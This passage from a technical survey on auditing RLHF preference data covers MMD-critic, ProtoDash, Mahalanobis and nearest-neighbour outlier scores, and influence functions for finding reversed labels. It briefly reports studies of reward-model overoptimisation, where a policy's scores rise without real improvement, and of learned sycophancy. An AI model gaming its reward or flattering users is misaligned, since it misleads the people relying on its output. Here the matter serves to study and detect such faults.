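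The same shift also affects the policy factor in Tang and colleagues' bound, which depends on how far the policy's responses have moved from those in the dataset. The factor is 6.0 here. With the earlier prompt factor of 2.9 and a root-mean-square error of 0.05, it raises the ceiling on the average error from 0.14 to 0.87, which guarantees almost nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

A common remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model, and continue. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators to label response pairs for 1,000 instructions per round. The retrained reward models became more robust each round, though for most methods the gains diminished after the third. The policy had only 410 million parameters,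 and larger ones may behave differently.

Pooling the pairs from every round worked much better than the other ways of combining them, such as keeping only the newest. Old pairs evidently remain useful after the policy has changed, even though they no longer represent its output. But whatever options Wolf and colleagues chose, some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round, meaning that the policy's scores rose without the policy getting better by the annotators' standard. The dataset and policy also change after every round, so a developer who follows this procedure has to measure coverage again each time.

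## Selecting typical examples and poorly represented ones

An auditor who knows how far a dataset lies from its target still has to decide which of 100,000 preference pairs to read. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed MMD-critic, a method for this kind of problem, in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* It first selects prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset, then selects criticisms, which are examples from the regions the prototypes represent badly. In their conference slides, they argue that people who see only typical examples tend to over-generalise from them.

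### Choosing the prototypes

MMD-critic looks for the set of prototypes $S$ with the smallest squared MMD to the full dataset of $n$ items. This is the same as maximising

$$J(S)=\frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is larger when the prototypes resemble the data, and the second lowers $J$ when the prototypes resemble each other. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so the method greedily adds one item at a time, choosing whichever raises $J$ most.

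Take a dataset of four points, 0, 0.5, 1 and 4, with the kernel $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2}$.

| Candidate | Average similarity to the data | Squared MMD as the only prototype | Squared MMD when added to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.537 | 0.417 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.639 | 0.212 | – |
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.417 | 0.204 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.991 | 0.101 |

The first prototype is 0.5, in the middle of the cluster. If the auditor allows a second, it is 4.

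A greedy search never undoes a choice, so it can miss the best set. But a theorem from 1978 guarantees that it reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value if $J$ is submodular, is zero for the empty set, and never falls as the set grows. Submodular means that an item never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it.

Kim and colleagues gave conditions on the kernel for this guarantee. Jitkrittum (2017) spells them out in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides about the paper. If every item has a similarity of 1 to itself, no two different items may have a similarity above $1/(n^3+2n^2-2n-3)$, where $n$ is the number of items. For four points the limit is 0.012, but the similarity between 0 and 0.5 is 0.78. For 100,000 preference pairs the limit is about $10^{-15}$. A kernel that narrow gives different pairs almost no similarity,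 so the choice of prototypes would be arbitrary.

The Gaussian kernel meets the condition only at tiny bandwidths, although the documentation for *MMDCritic*, Xplique's implementation of the method, recommends the kernel for meeting it. Because of this limit, the guarantee probably won't cover any useful audit. Greedy search can still do well without the guarantee, and in the example no other pair of points has a lower squared MMD than 0.5 and 4.

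### Choosing the criticisms

To find what the prototypes miss, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density of the prototypes:

$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac1{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

A positive value means the prototypes under-represent the region around $x$, and a negative value means they over-represent it. With 0.5 as the only prototype, the witness is +0.25 at 4 and −0.24 at both 0 and 1. MMD-critic ranks the remaining items by the absolute value of the witness, so it selects 4 as the criticism.

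With two prototypes, 4 is one of them. The witness at 0 and 1 is now +0.15, and these two points become the criticisms, although the data haven't changed. The criticisms therefore depend on the number of prototypes. They can also depend on the order of selection, since 0 and 1 would have made an equally good pair of prototypes, with a squared MMD of 0.101, and would have left 4 as the criticism.

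In their slides, Kim and colleagues leave choosing the number of prototypes to future work. One option is to stop when another prototype barely improves the objective. An auditor could also run the selection with, say, 20, 50 and 200 prototypes and first review the criticisms that appear in every run.

When the auditor wants several criticisms, the method chooses the set $C$ that maximises

$$\sum_{l\in C}|f(x_l)|+\log\det K_C$$

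where $K_C$ is the matrix of similarities among the criticisms. The log-determinant makes the list more varied. For two criticisms with similarity $s$ it equals $\ln(1-s^2)$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and −3.9 if $s=0.99$. With a Gaussian kernel the absolute witness value can't exceed 1, so two near-duplicates will rarely both make the list. If a contractor has added 300 near-identical pairs promoting a painkiller, the reviewer might see one of them, and would have to look up its neighbours to discover the rest.

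This term matters even more in large datasets, because a single odd item barely affects the witness function. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 copies each of 0, 0.5 and 1, but only one 4. If one copy of 0.5 is the prototype, the witness function at 4 is 0.0004. Its largest absolute value, 0.15, is at the other copies of 0.5, because the prototype puts too much weight there. The first criticism would therefore be an exact copy of the prototype, which is useless to a reviewer. The second would be 4, because it is so unlike the first that it incurs almost no penalty.

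An auditor can avoid the useless entries by keeping the sign of the witness and ranking only the positive values. This ranking still favours groups of neglected items over isolated ones.

### Tests with people and with digits

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study to test whether the examples help people understand a dataset, and Jitkrittum's slides reproduce the details. Four participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new image belonged to. Each answered 21 questions, the first three for practice. The researchers showed the groups in four ways, and each participant saw all four.

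| What participants saw | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% (20) | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% (41) | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% (38) | 1.31 |
| All images, 100 per species | 56% (33) | 1.86 |

The first three conditions used equal numbers of images, so the amount of material can't explain the differences between them. Prototypes seem to have helped, but the evidence that criticisms helped is weak. Adding criticisms raised accuracy by 12.5 points, which is small next to the standard deviations, and participants took about a third longer per question. There were also very few participants (three, according to Kim and colleagues' slides).

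In the paper's reviews, published by the machine learning conference NIPS (2016), one referee pointed out that participants might have done as well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another thought the criticism step looked like outlier selection and objected that the paper compared it with no outlier method. These comparisons are the most important ones for an audit, since the auditor could easily read random pairs or outliers instead.

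The other quantitative test covered only the prototypes. Kim and colleagues selected up to about 4,000 prototypes from the USPS set of handwritten digits and gave each test image the label of its nearest prototype. The error rate was similar to or lower than that of k-medoids and another prototype method. It fell especially fast over the first few prototypes, which is encouraging for an auditor with time to read only a few dozen examples.

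Prototypes may also match how people think about categories. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi et al., 2022), people edited images that a model had misclassified to make them clearly belong to another class. They made larger changes than most algorithms do, and their versions were closer to the new class's prototypes, which the study had found with MMD-critic.

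### Weighted prototypes and medoids

MMD-critic gives all prototypes equal weight. In the four-point example, the point 4 therefore counts for half of the summary although it is only a quarter of the data. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) lets the weights vary, as long as none is negative. The best weights for the prototypes 0.5 and 4 are 0.64 and 0.25, which reduce the squared MMD from 0.101 to 0.019. An auditor can also use the weights to estimate roughly how much of the dataset each prototype represents.

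At each step, ProtoDash adds the item with the highest value of a weighted witness function, which is the item that the current prototypes represent worst. The method works with any positive definite kernel, though its guarantee is weaker than 63% and depends on the kernel. Its criticisms are the items farthest from the prototypes, or those with the least weight.

ProtoDash can also select prototypes from one dataset to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues tested this by choosing 200 prototypes from 1,500 images of handwritten digits to match test sets increasingly dominated by one digit. When a test set contained only one digit, almost all the prototypes ProtoDash chose were of that digit. K-medoids did slightly better when all digits were equally common, but ProtoDash overtook it as the imbalance grew. A pharmacy could use ProtoDash to select preference pairs from a large public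 dataset that match its own customers' questions.

K-medoids is an older, simpler method that chooses $m$ real items, called medoids, to minimise the total distance from every item to its nearest medoid. With one medoid, 0.5 and 1 tie in the four-point example, each at a total distance of 4.5 from the other points. The outlier pulls the choice towards itself because its full distance is added to the total, as it is in the Wasserstein distance.

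A related objective adds up each item's similarity to its most similar representative. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this sum is submodular for any non-negative similarities, so the 63% guarantee holds at ordinary bandwidths. The survey also warns that this kind of coverage does not preserve rare behaviour unless someone builds that requirement into the objective. One question about a child's dose among 100,000 pairs adds at most 1 to the sum, so a set of representatives can score highly without including it.

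### What each representation would bring up

With prompt embeddings, the prototypes would be the pharmacy's usual questions about side effects, interactions and missed doses. The criticisms would be groups of questions that the prototypes don't represent, perhaps about travelling with medicines. But criticisms come from the dataset, so if no pair concerns a child's dose, they can't reveal that gap.

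To find missing topics, an auditor can instead compute the witness function between the target and the dataset. In the earlier example, where code made up 2% of the dataset and 40% of the target, the category kernel gives a witness (target minus dataset) of +0.38 for code, −0.20 for chat and −0.18 for safety. With embeddings, the auditor can evaluate the function at each customer question in the logs and read the questions with the highest values, which are the most under-represented in the dataset.

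Using the embedding difference $e_A-e_B$, without the label, would pick out common and uncommon kinds of contrast between responses. One prototype might be a long answer against a short one, and a criticism might be a pair in which one answer is in Spanish. But if the order of A and B is random, the differences are spread symmetrically around zero, and a wide kernel will favour pairs near zero, whose responses are almost identical. Averaging $k(v,v')$ and $k(v,-v')$ removes the effect of order. Neither version can show that a label is wrong, because neither uses the label.

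Chosen-minus-rejected differences can reveal reversed labels, at least in principle. Suppose 95% of pairs have a difference of +1 along a single coordinate, the clarity of the warning, and the other 5% have −1 because someone reversed their labels. With the kernel from the four-point example and one prototype at +1, the witness is +0.049 at the reversed pairs and −0.049 at the correctly labeled ones. These values differ only in sign, so MMD-critic's usual ranking by absolute value would mix the two groups.

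A scripting error could reverse the labels of a quarter of the pairs in the dataset, and one of those pairs might well become a prototype. A reviewer should therefore check the labels of both the prototypes and the criticisms.

The differences between chosen and rejected responses share a direction much less clearly in real pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared language models' internal activations for chosen and rejected responses. The two groups mostly overlapped, but their averages were distinct, and shuffling the labels removed this separation. The difference between the averages equals the average chosen-minus-rejected difference, so the sign of a pair's difference carries some information about the preference. But with so much overlap, many sound pairs probably have differences that point against the average. The separation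 was weaker for HH-RLHF, which the study attributes to noisier annotations.

### Reading the results

Suppose that in every prototype the annotator chose the answer with the clearer warning, but in one criticism the annotator chose a short answer with no warning. The label may be wrong, or the customer's question may have needed only a short answer. To find out, the reviewer has to read the prompt and both responses, and should ideally judge the pair before seeing the original label.

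Showing each criticism with its nearest prototype and a few neighbours helps the reviewer tell whether it belongs to a group. Even so, the reason it was selected may not be obvious. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the model matched them by colour when it was responding to shape. Similarly, a reviewer might think a criticism was selected for its medical content when the embedding mainly reflects that the answer is a bulleted list.

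The selection also goes out of date. In *SAMOSA*, a study of choosing images to label, Kim, Khanna and Agiollo (2025) point out that criticisms are relative to the current prototypes, so new criticisms emerge as the labelled data grow. If the pharmacy collects more pairs in response to an audit, it has to run the selection again.

### Running it on 100,000 pairs

The similarities between 100,000 pairs form a matrix with 10 billion entries, which takes 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Greedy selection works without storing the full matrix. The auditor can compute it in blocks and keep only each pair's average similarity to the dataset, which is 100,000 numbers. Each new prototype then requires one column of similarities, so 200 prototypes require 20 million entries, or 80 megabytes.

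Sampling reduces the computation needed for the first step. If the auditor estimates each average from 2,000 random pairs, the standard error is at most about 0.011. This is precise enough to find a neglected group that makes up 5% of the dataset, but not one that makes up 0.5%.

*Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) replaces the kernel with random waves. Its method, QMAC, draws random frequencies and compares each wave's average over a subset with its average over the full dataset. When the frequencies come from a normal distribution, the average squared difference estimates the squared MMD for a Gaussian kernel. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of items instead of its square.

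QMAC uses five frequency bands, equivalent to kernel bandwidths from a quarter to four times the median distance. In a test on 9,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed samples, low frequencies (wide kernels) were more sensitive to missing tasks and high frequencies (narrow kernels) to noise. An auditor might therefore use a wide kernel to look for coverage gaps and a narrow one to look for corrupted items.

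### Evidence from text and preference data

Nobody appears to have published a test of MMD-critic on preference pairs. The evidence for using it there comes from results on images, customer records and, more recently, other kinds of text.

The most relevant results on text come from *ICLHerd* (Wen and Mou, 2026), which selected training examples from a pool of 5.8 million instructions with answers. It greedily picks examples that resemble a small target set and differ from those already chosen, much as MMD-critic picks prototypes. A 1.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples selected this way averaged 36.2 points across five tasks, compared with 32.8 for the best earlier method in the comparison and 26.5 for random selection.

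The choice of kernel made a large difference. On a multilingual question-answering test, examples selected with a bandwidth based on the median distance gave a score of 60.0. When Wen and Mou made the kernel ten times as concentrated, the score fell to 43.1, below the 48.3 for random selection. On a mathematics test, the same change raised the score from 56.3 to 58.8. They left out the penalty for similar examples in these runs. There may be no single good setting for preference pairs either.

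These experiments show that matching distributions can find useful training text. They don't test criticisms, and selecting good examples is a different task from finding faulty ones.

Researchers have applied related methods to preference data, but mainly to decide what to label or train on. *REAL* (2024) splits the candidate responses to a prompt into two clusters, and in one of its strategies annotators compare the responses nearest the two centres. *AMPO* (2025) also clusters responses and uses the worst-rated one from each cluster as a negative example, so that training covers rare kinds of failure. *LRHP* (2024) learns a representation of the whole preference pair and uses it to find pairs that match a small set expressing a particular preference. This representation might suit MMD-critic better than a general text embedding, since it comes from a model trained on preferences, but it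 could also encode the dataset's artifacts.

Few selection methods are designed for preference data, so *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) adapted several of its baselines from methods for instruction data.

In a direct test, reviewers would examine equal numbers of criticisms, outliers and randomly chosen pairs, mixed together so that they can't tell which is which. They would record every wrong label, artifact or other fault they found. If 10% of random pairs and 20% of criticisms are faulty, about 200 pairs from each source would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could also plant faults to measure how many the reviewers miss. The test should cover several embeddings, bandwidths and numbers of prototypes, chosen in advance so that nobody can report only the best combination.

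Researchers would also need to test whether correcting the faults improves the reward model. They could adapt the method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which studied which HH-RLHF pairs to label. It trained reward models on 50 random splits of the data and included random selection as a baseline. Each reward model then chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and two other reward models judged the choices. For an audit, human judges would be safer, because the judging models may have learned the same artifacts from their own training data.

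## Outlier scores compared with influence functions

Prototypes and criticisms give a reviewer a few dozen pairs to read, but ranking all 100,000 pairs requires a score for each. An outlier score measures how far a pair lies from a reference sample, while an influence function estimates how the pair affects a reward model trained on it. The two methods can rank a pair with a reversed label completely differently.

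### Two ways to measure distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes an item's vector $z$ and the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$ of a reference sample, and returns one number:

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m)}$$

The $S^{-1}$ term gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference sample varies little. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, a point two units from the mean along the first is at distance 2, but a point one unit from the mean along the second is at distance 5.

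In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied this distance to the internal features of image classifiers. They computed a mean for each class and measured each image's distance to the nearest mean. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the score rejected 90.9% of images from an unfamiliar collection, compared with 45.6% for the previous best method.

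The Mahalanobis distance works best when the data form a single roughly elliptical cloud, or one cloud per class. The k-nearest-neighbour score does not make that assumption. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version in which the auditor scales every vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the item to the $k$-th closest member of the reference sample. With CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this score wrongly accepted 29% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance.

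The choice of $k$ matters if the reference sample is the dataset itself. A painkiller promoter's 300 near-identical pairs are one another's nearest neighbours, so they look normal at $k=5$ and may stand out only when $k$ exceeds 300.

Both scores are designed to find unfamiliar inputs, but a pair with a reversed label may look entirely ordinary.

### Why distance can miss a reversed label

For embedding differences, where reversing the label turns $v$ into $-v$, the squared distance expands to

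$$d^2(\pm v)=v^\top S^{-1}v\;\mp\;2\,v^\top S^{-1}m\;+\;m^\top S^{-1}m$$

Only the middle term depends on the label, so

$$d^2(-v)-d^2(v)=4\,v^\top S^{-1}m$$

If the mean $m$ is zero, the two distances are identical.

In the pharmacy example, the two coordinates are clarity of the warning and length, and one pair has $v=(0.8, 0.1)$. If annotators nearly always prefer the clearer warning, the mean might be $(0.7, 0)$ with variances of 0.09 and 0.25. The squared distance is then 0.15 with the correct label and 25.0 with the label reversed. If the prompts call for clear warnings only slightly more often than for brief reassurance, the mean might be $(0.05, 0)$ and the first variance 0.6. The squared distances are then 0.98 and 1.24, which are too close to reveal the reversed label.

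Even when the mean is well away from zero, the distance may still not separate reversed pairs from sound ones, because it adds up deviations in every coordinate, most of which are unrelated to the label. Suppose sound differences follow a normal distribution whose mean is at Mahalanobis distance 1 from zero. The sign of $v^\top S^{-1}m$ is then right for 84% of sound pairs, which is a fairly strong signal. The table shows how well two scores would separate reversed pairs from sound ones in this case.

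| Coordinates in the embedding | AUC of the Mahalanobis distance | AUC of the signed score $-v^\top S^{-1}m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 4,096 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The information about the label is there in all three rows. At 4,096 coordinates the distance buries it in irrelevant variation.

Nearest-neighbour scores also fail when sound pairs point in both directions, because a reversed pair then has sound pairs as neighbours. This happens along the pharmacy's length coordinate.

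This derivation applies to differences, but the main published comparison, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), concatenated the reward model's internal activations for the chosen and rejected responses. Reversing the label swaps the two halves of that vector, which leaves their sum unchanged and flips the sign of their difference. If swapping the halves doesn't alter the covariance matrix, the squared distance splits into a part for the sum and a part for the difference, and only the second part changes, again by $4v^\top S^{-1}m$ (with $m$ and $S$ now describing the differences). Otherwise further terms appear, which could make a reversal easier or harder to detect. So the derivation gives a possible reason for distance to do badly in that study, but it doesn't prove that it had to.

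### What an influence function estimates

The most direct way to learn what a pair does to a reward model is to train the model with and without it. For 15,000 pairs that would take 15,001 training runs. An influence function replaces the retraining with a calculation at the trained model's parameters $\theta$. In Min and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified, the score of training pair $i$ is

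$$\mathcal I(i)=-\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

The term $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the pair's loss. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply that loss rises when the parameters move. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ estimates how the parameters would shift if the pair had slightly more weight. Multiplying by the gradient of $L_{\text{val}}$, the loss on a validation set that the auditor trusts, converts this shift into a change in validation loss. A positive score means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse on the validation set.

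Unlike a distance, this score changes sign when the label does. In a reward model that takes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label and let $g$ be the sum of $(1-p_j)v_j$ over the validation pairs. Then

$$\mathcal I=-(1-p)\,g^\top H^{-1}v\ \text{ with the correct label,}\qquad \mathcal I=+\,p\,g^\top H^{-1}v\ \text{ with the label reversed.}$$

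For the ibuprofen pair, where $p=0.69$, a value of 2 for $g^\top H^{-1}v$ gives scores of −0.62 and +1.38.

The Hessian also raises the scores of pairs that cover something rare. The loss is nearly flat in directions where the dataset has few informative comparisons, so dividing by its curvature gives a large number. A wrong label on one of the pharmacy's few comparisons of children's doses would therefore tend to score higher than the same mistake in a familiar comparison. This is sensible because few other pairs can correct the mistake.

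Influence scores depend on the validation set, which determines which changes count as harm. To look for annotators who favour longer responses, Min and colleagues used held-out pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. A training pair that teaches the model to reward length for its own sake raises the loss on these pairs, so it gets a positive score.

### Making the calculation affordable

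The full Hessian of a large reward model is too large to invert. Min and colleagues made it smaller by fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. That still left 42 million trainable parameters, and their Hessian would take about 7 petabytes to store.

They therefore used an approximation called DataInf, from Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*. For losses like the Bradley-Terry one, the average of $g_ig_i^\top$ can stand in for the Hessian, where $g_i$ is the gradient for training pair $i$. A small constant $\lambda$ on the diagonal makes the matrix invertible. DataInf then averages the inverses of the individual matrices instead of inverting their average:

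$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\;\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_i\Big(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+g_i^\top g_i}\Big)$$

Each term on the right has a simple formula, so the whole influence score reduces to dot products between gradients.

The two sides can differ a lot. With one parameter, $\lambda=0.1$ and two pairs with squared gradients of 0.1 and 1.9, the left side is 0.91 and the right side is 2.75. An error like this would multiply every score by the same factor and keep the ranking the same, but with many parameters the error can differ by direction and reorder the pairs. Kwon and colleagues prove that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. In their tests on a small language model, DataInf came closer to exact influence than the alternatives did, but it generally became less accurate as they raised the LoRA rank (the size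 of the added matrices) from 1 to 4. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a much larger model, where nobody can check DataInf against the exact values.

DataInf needs the gradient of every training pair, and the gradients for 100,000 pairs would fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient by shuffling its 42 million entries, multiplying each entry by +1 or −1 at random, dividing the entries into 65,536 bins and summing each bin. Every gradient gets the same shuffle and signs, so in the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of matching entries are unchanged and the products of non-matching entries cancel on average. This reduced the storage to 24.4 gigabytes. Scores computed from the compressed gradients had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with DataInf's and detected reversed labels about equally well.

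Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the scores took another 92 seconds, while ordinary DataInf took 28.8 hours. An auditor who keeps the compressed gradients can try a second validation set with little extra compute, because only the new validation pairs need their gradients computed.

### A test with planted reversals

Min and colleagues took two samples of 15,000 pairs from the helpful half of HH-RLHF and planted a different bias in each. In the first, they marked the longer response as preferred in a fifth of the pairs, which reversed 6.56% of all the labels. In the second, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each response's sycophancy, meaning how much it flattered or simply agreed with the user, on a five-point scale. The researchers reversed the label wherever the chosen response was less sycophantic by under 1.5 points, which affected 4.17% of the sample.

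They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each corrupted sample and tried to find the reversed pairs. The validation sets contained 2,629 pairs with a shorter chosen response and 171 with a less sycophantic one.

| Detector | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Average precision, length | Average precision, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 0.237 | 0.121 |
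| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 | 0.094 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.079 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 | 0.083 | 0.047 |

Average precision summarises how many flagged pairs are reversed. Chance would give about 0.066 for length and 0.042 for sycophancy, so influence functions scored roughly three times chance and the distances scored barely above it.

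Min and colleagues gave the distance detectors an advantage by reporting them at whichever of the model's 32 layers, and whichever $k$, gave the best AUC. An auditor without the answers couldn't make that choice. The Mahalanobis distance was also at a disadvantage, because it needs the inverse of a covariance matrix with 8,192 rows, and neither validation set is large enough to make that matrix invertible. The appendix that defines this baseline doesn't mention any correction, so a well-tuned version might do better.

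Entropy's poor performance is simpler to explain because entropy doesn't use the label. It is highest when the model rates the two responses equally, and it is the same for a 69% preference in either direction. Confidence, which is the reward gap expressed as a probability, does use the label, but here it came from a model that had trained for four epochs on the labels it was meant to check.

The table omits a much cruder detector, which flags every pair whose chosen response is longer. It would catch every planted length reversal, because all of them made the longer response the winner. Its AUC depends on how often annotators originally chose the shorter response, which was about 33% of the time judging by the training sample and 43% in the validation data. Those shares give an AUC of 0.64 or 0.69, so comparing word counts would have beaten every detector in the table except influence. Influence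 still does better, probably because it also reflects whether the longer response was better, but its AUC lead over a sensible simple method is closer to 0.1 to 0.15 than 0.2.

Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro to pick the more helpful response after seeing three examples. At the same false alarm rate, influence functions detected 5.3% more of the length reversals than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, they detected 14.8% more than GPT-4o and 11.9% more than Gemini. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. Both models date from 2024, and far stronger ones are now available, so this part of the comparison may no longer hold.

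Even the detector with the best AUC leaves auditors a lot to read, and most would read only the top of the list. To catch 80% of the length reversals, the influence detector wrongly flags 34% of the sound pairs, which in this sample means reading about 5,500 pairs to find 790 reversed ones. For sycophancy, it means reading about 7,800 to find 500.

### What reviewers found in the original labels

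Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones, so Min and colleagues repeated the procedure on the unaltered labels. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random pairs without knowing which response the original annotator had chosen.

| Pairs reviewed | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: top 100 by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
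| Length: random 100 | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy: top 100 by influence | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: random 100 | 33 | 59 | 8 |

One of the flagged prompts came from someone locked out of their car. The original annotator had chosen an answer about getting a jump-start through a car-sharing app over a shorter one that suggested calling roadside assistance.

These results are good evidence that influence can help reviewers find real mistakes. In the length sample, flagged pairs were 3.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as random ones. The ratio was only 1.7 in the sycophancy sample, where reviewers disagreed with a third of the labels even on randomly chosen pairs, so some of those disagreements probably reflect differences of taste.

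The same numbers give a reason not to correct labels automatically. Reversing all 100 length labels would correct 47 and make 38 wrong, for a net gain of nine. If the flagged pairs were split evenly between right and wrong labels, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about a third of the time. Reading the 100 pairs first would correct the same 47 without introducing errors, assuming that the reviewers are right. It would still leave most of the wrong labels in the dataset. If 13% of the sample is mislabelled, it contains about 1,950 wrong labels, and the top 100 includes 2.4% of them.

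Min and colleagues tried automatic correction on the corrupted samples. In the length experiment, they reversed as many of the highest-scoring labels as they had corrupted. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on the concise validation pairs and fell from 44.9% to 40.8% on the remaining validation pairs, where the chosen response is longer. Across both groups, accuracy was 47% before the correction and 49% after it. A model trained on the clean data also reached only 49%, no better than chance, while Le and colleagues' model of the same size reached 72.6% on helpfulness pairs from the same dataset. Until someone explains these low accuracies, the length result is weak evidence about whether the correction improved the reward model.

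The sycophancy figures look more normal. Reversing 1.5 times as many labels as the researchers had planted raised the combined accuracy from 64% to 70%, slightly above the 68% from clean data. But accuracy improved most on the pairs used to compute the influence scores, so some of this gain may be overfitting.

### Reversing and deleting

Deleting a suspicious pair is a milder step than reversing its label. If a wrong label has a reward gap of −0.8, deleting the pair removes a push of 0.69 in the wrong direction. Reversing the label also adds a push of 0.31 in the right direction, for a total change of 1. The difference is larger for a pair that the model has memorised. If its gap is +3, deleting it removes a push of only 0.05, while reversing it still changes the push by 1. If the label was right, reversing it does more damage than deleting the pair, by the same factor.

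*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) gives some experimental evidence that scores suit the second kind of change. It found influence particularly effective at picking examples whose supervision, when rewritten, strongly changes a model's behaviour.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested deleting pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between two summaries of the same text. To save computation, they kept only about 8,500 pairs, mostly short ones, and dropped the source texts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model, estimated each pair's influence on 100 random validation pairs, removed the pairs estimated to be most harmful, and retrained the model.

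Removing 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy estimate is about 1.5 points, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that the gain over the full dataset is not statistically significant. Removing pairs by influence still did better at this level than removing them at random. Without the source text, though, neither the model nor anyone checking its data could detect inaccurate summaries, so the experiment probably missed many of the faults that matter in summaries.

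Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the training and validation gradients. It was about as good as chance at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Deleting the 30% of pairs it ranked most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while deleting the top 30% by influence left accuracy at about 56%. The two methods mostly selected the same pairs as most harmful, but their most helpful pairs overlapped little. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that the Hessian matters more for harmful pairs because they lie where the loss curves steeply.

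An auditor who reads "influence score" in a report should therefore ask which method produced it, because a method that works well for finding useful pairs may be no help in finding bad ones.

High helpfulness scores can also be misleading. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for helpfulness by gradient similarity, divided them into thirds and continued DPO training on each third separately. The least helpful third made the model worse on held-out pairs, and the middle third gave the steadiest improvement. With the most helpful third, held-out loss fell at first and then rose. They attribute this to overfitting, since a validation set is an imperfect guide to what people want.

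They also found that a pair which helps one model can harm another. An audit scores the data with a provisional reward model, so its results may not carry over to the final one. Scoring again with the final architecture would help, and a faster substitute for the influence score might make that practical. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair's loss under the current model with its loss under a model trained on the validation set. For one of their models, the difference correlated with the influence score at 0.77. Computing this difference together with another fast score took five minutes for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with ten hours for the influence score.

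Some faults are spread across a dataset rather than concentrated in individual pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that filtering out up to 60,000 items by a related attribution method barely reduced a model's sycophancy, although the same method worked for other behaviours. The model had learned a consistent difference between the systems that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. When almost every pair carries a little of that difference, a model can still learn it after the worst pairs are removed.

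### Where similarity does better

Influence functions don't always beat methods that compare texts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned chat models on 20 harmful instructions mixed with ordinary ones, then tried to trace a harmful answer back to the harmful training examples. With about 230 ordinary examples in the mix, the top match from the influence method DataInf was harmful 7% of the time for one model and 10% for the other. Choosing the training example with the most similar internal representation picked a harmful example 98% and 96% of the time.

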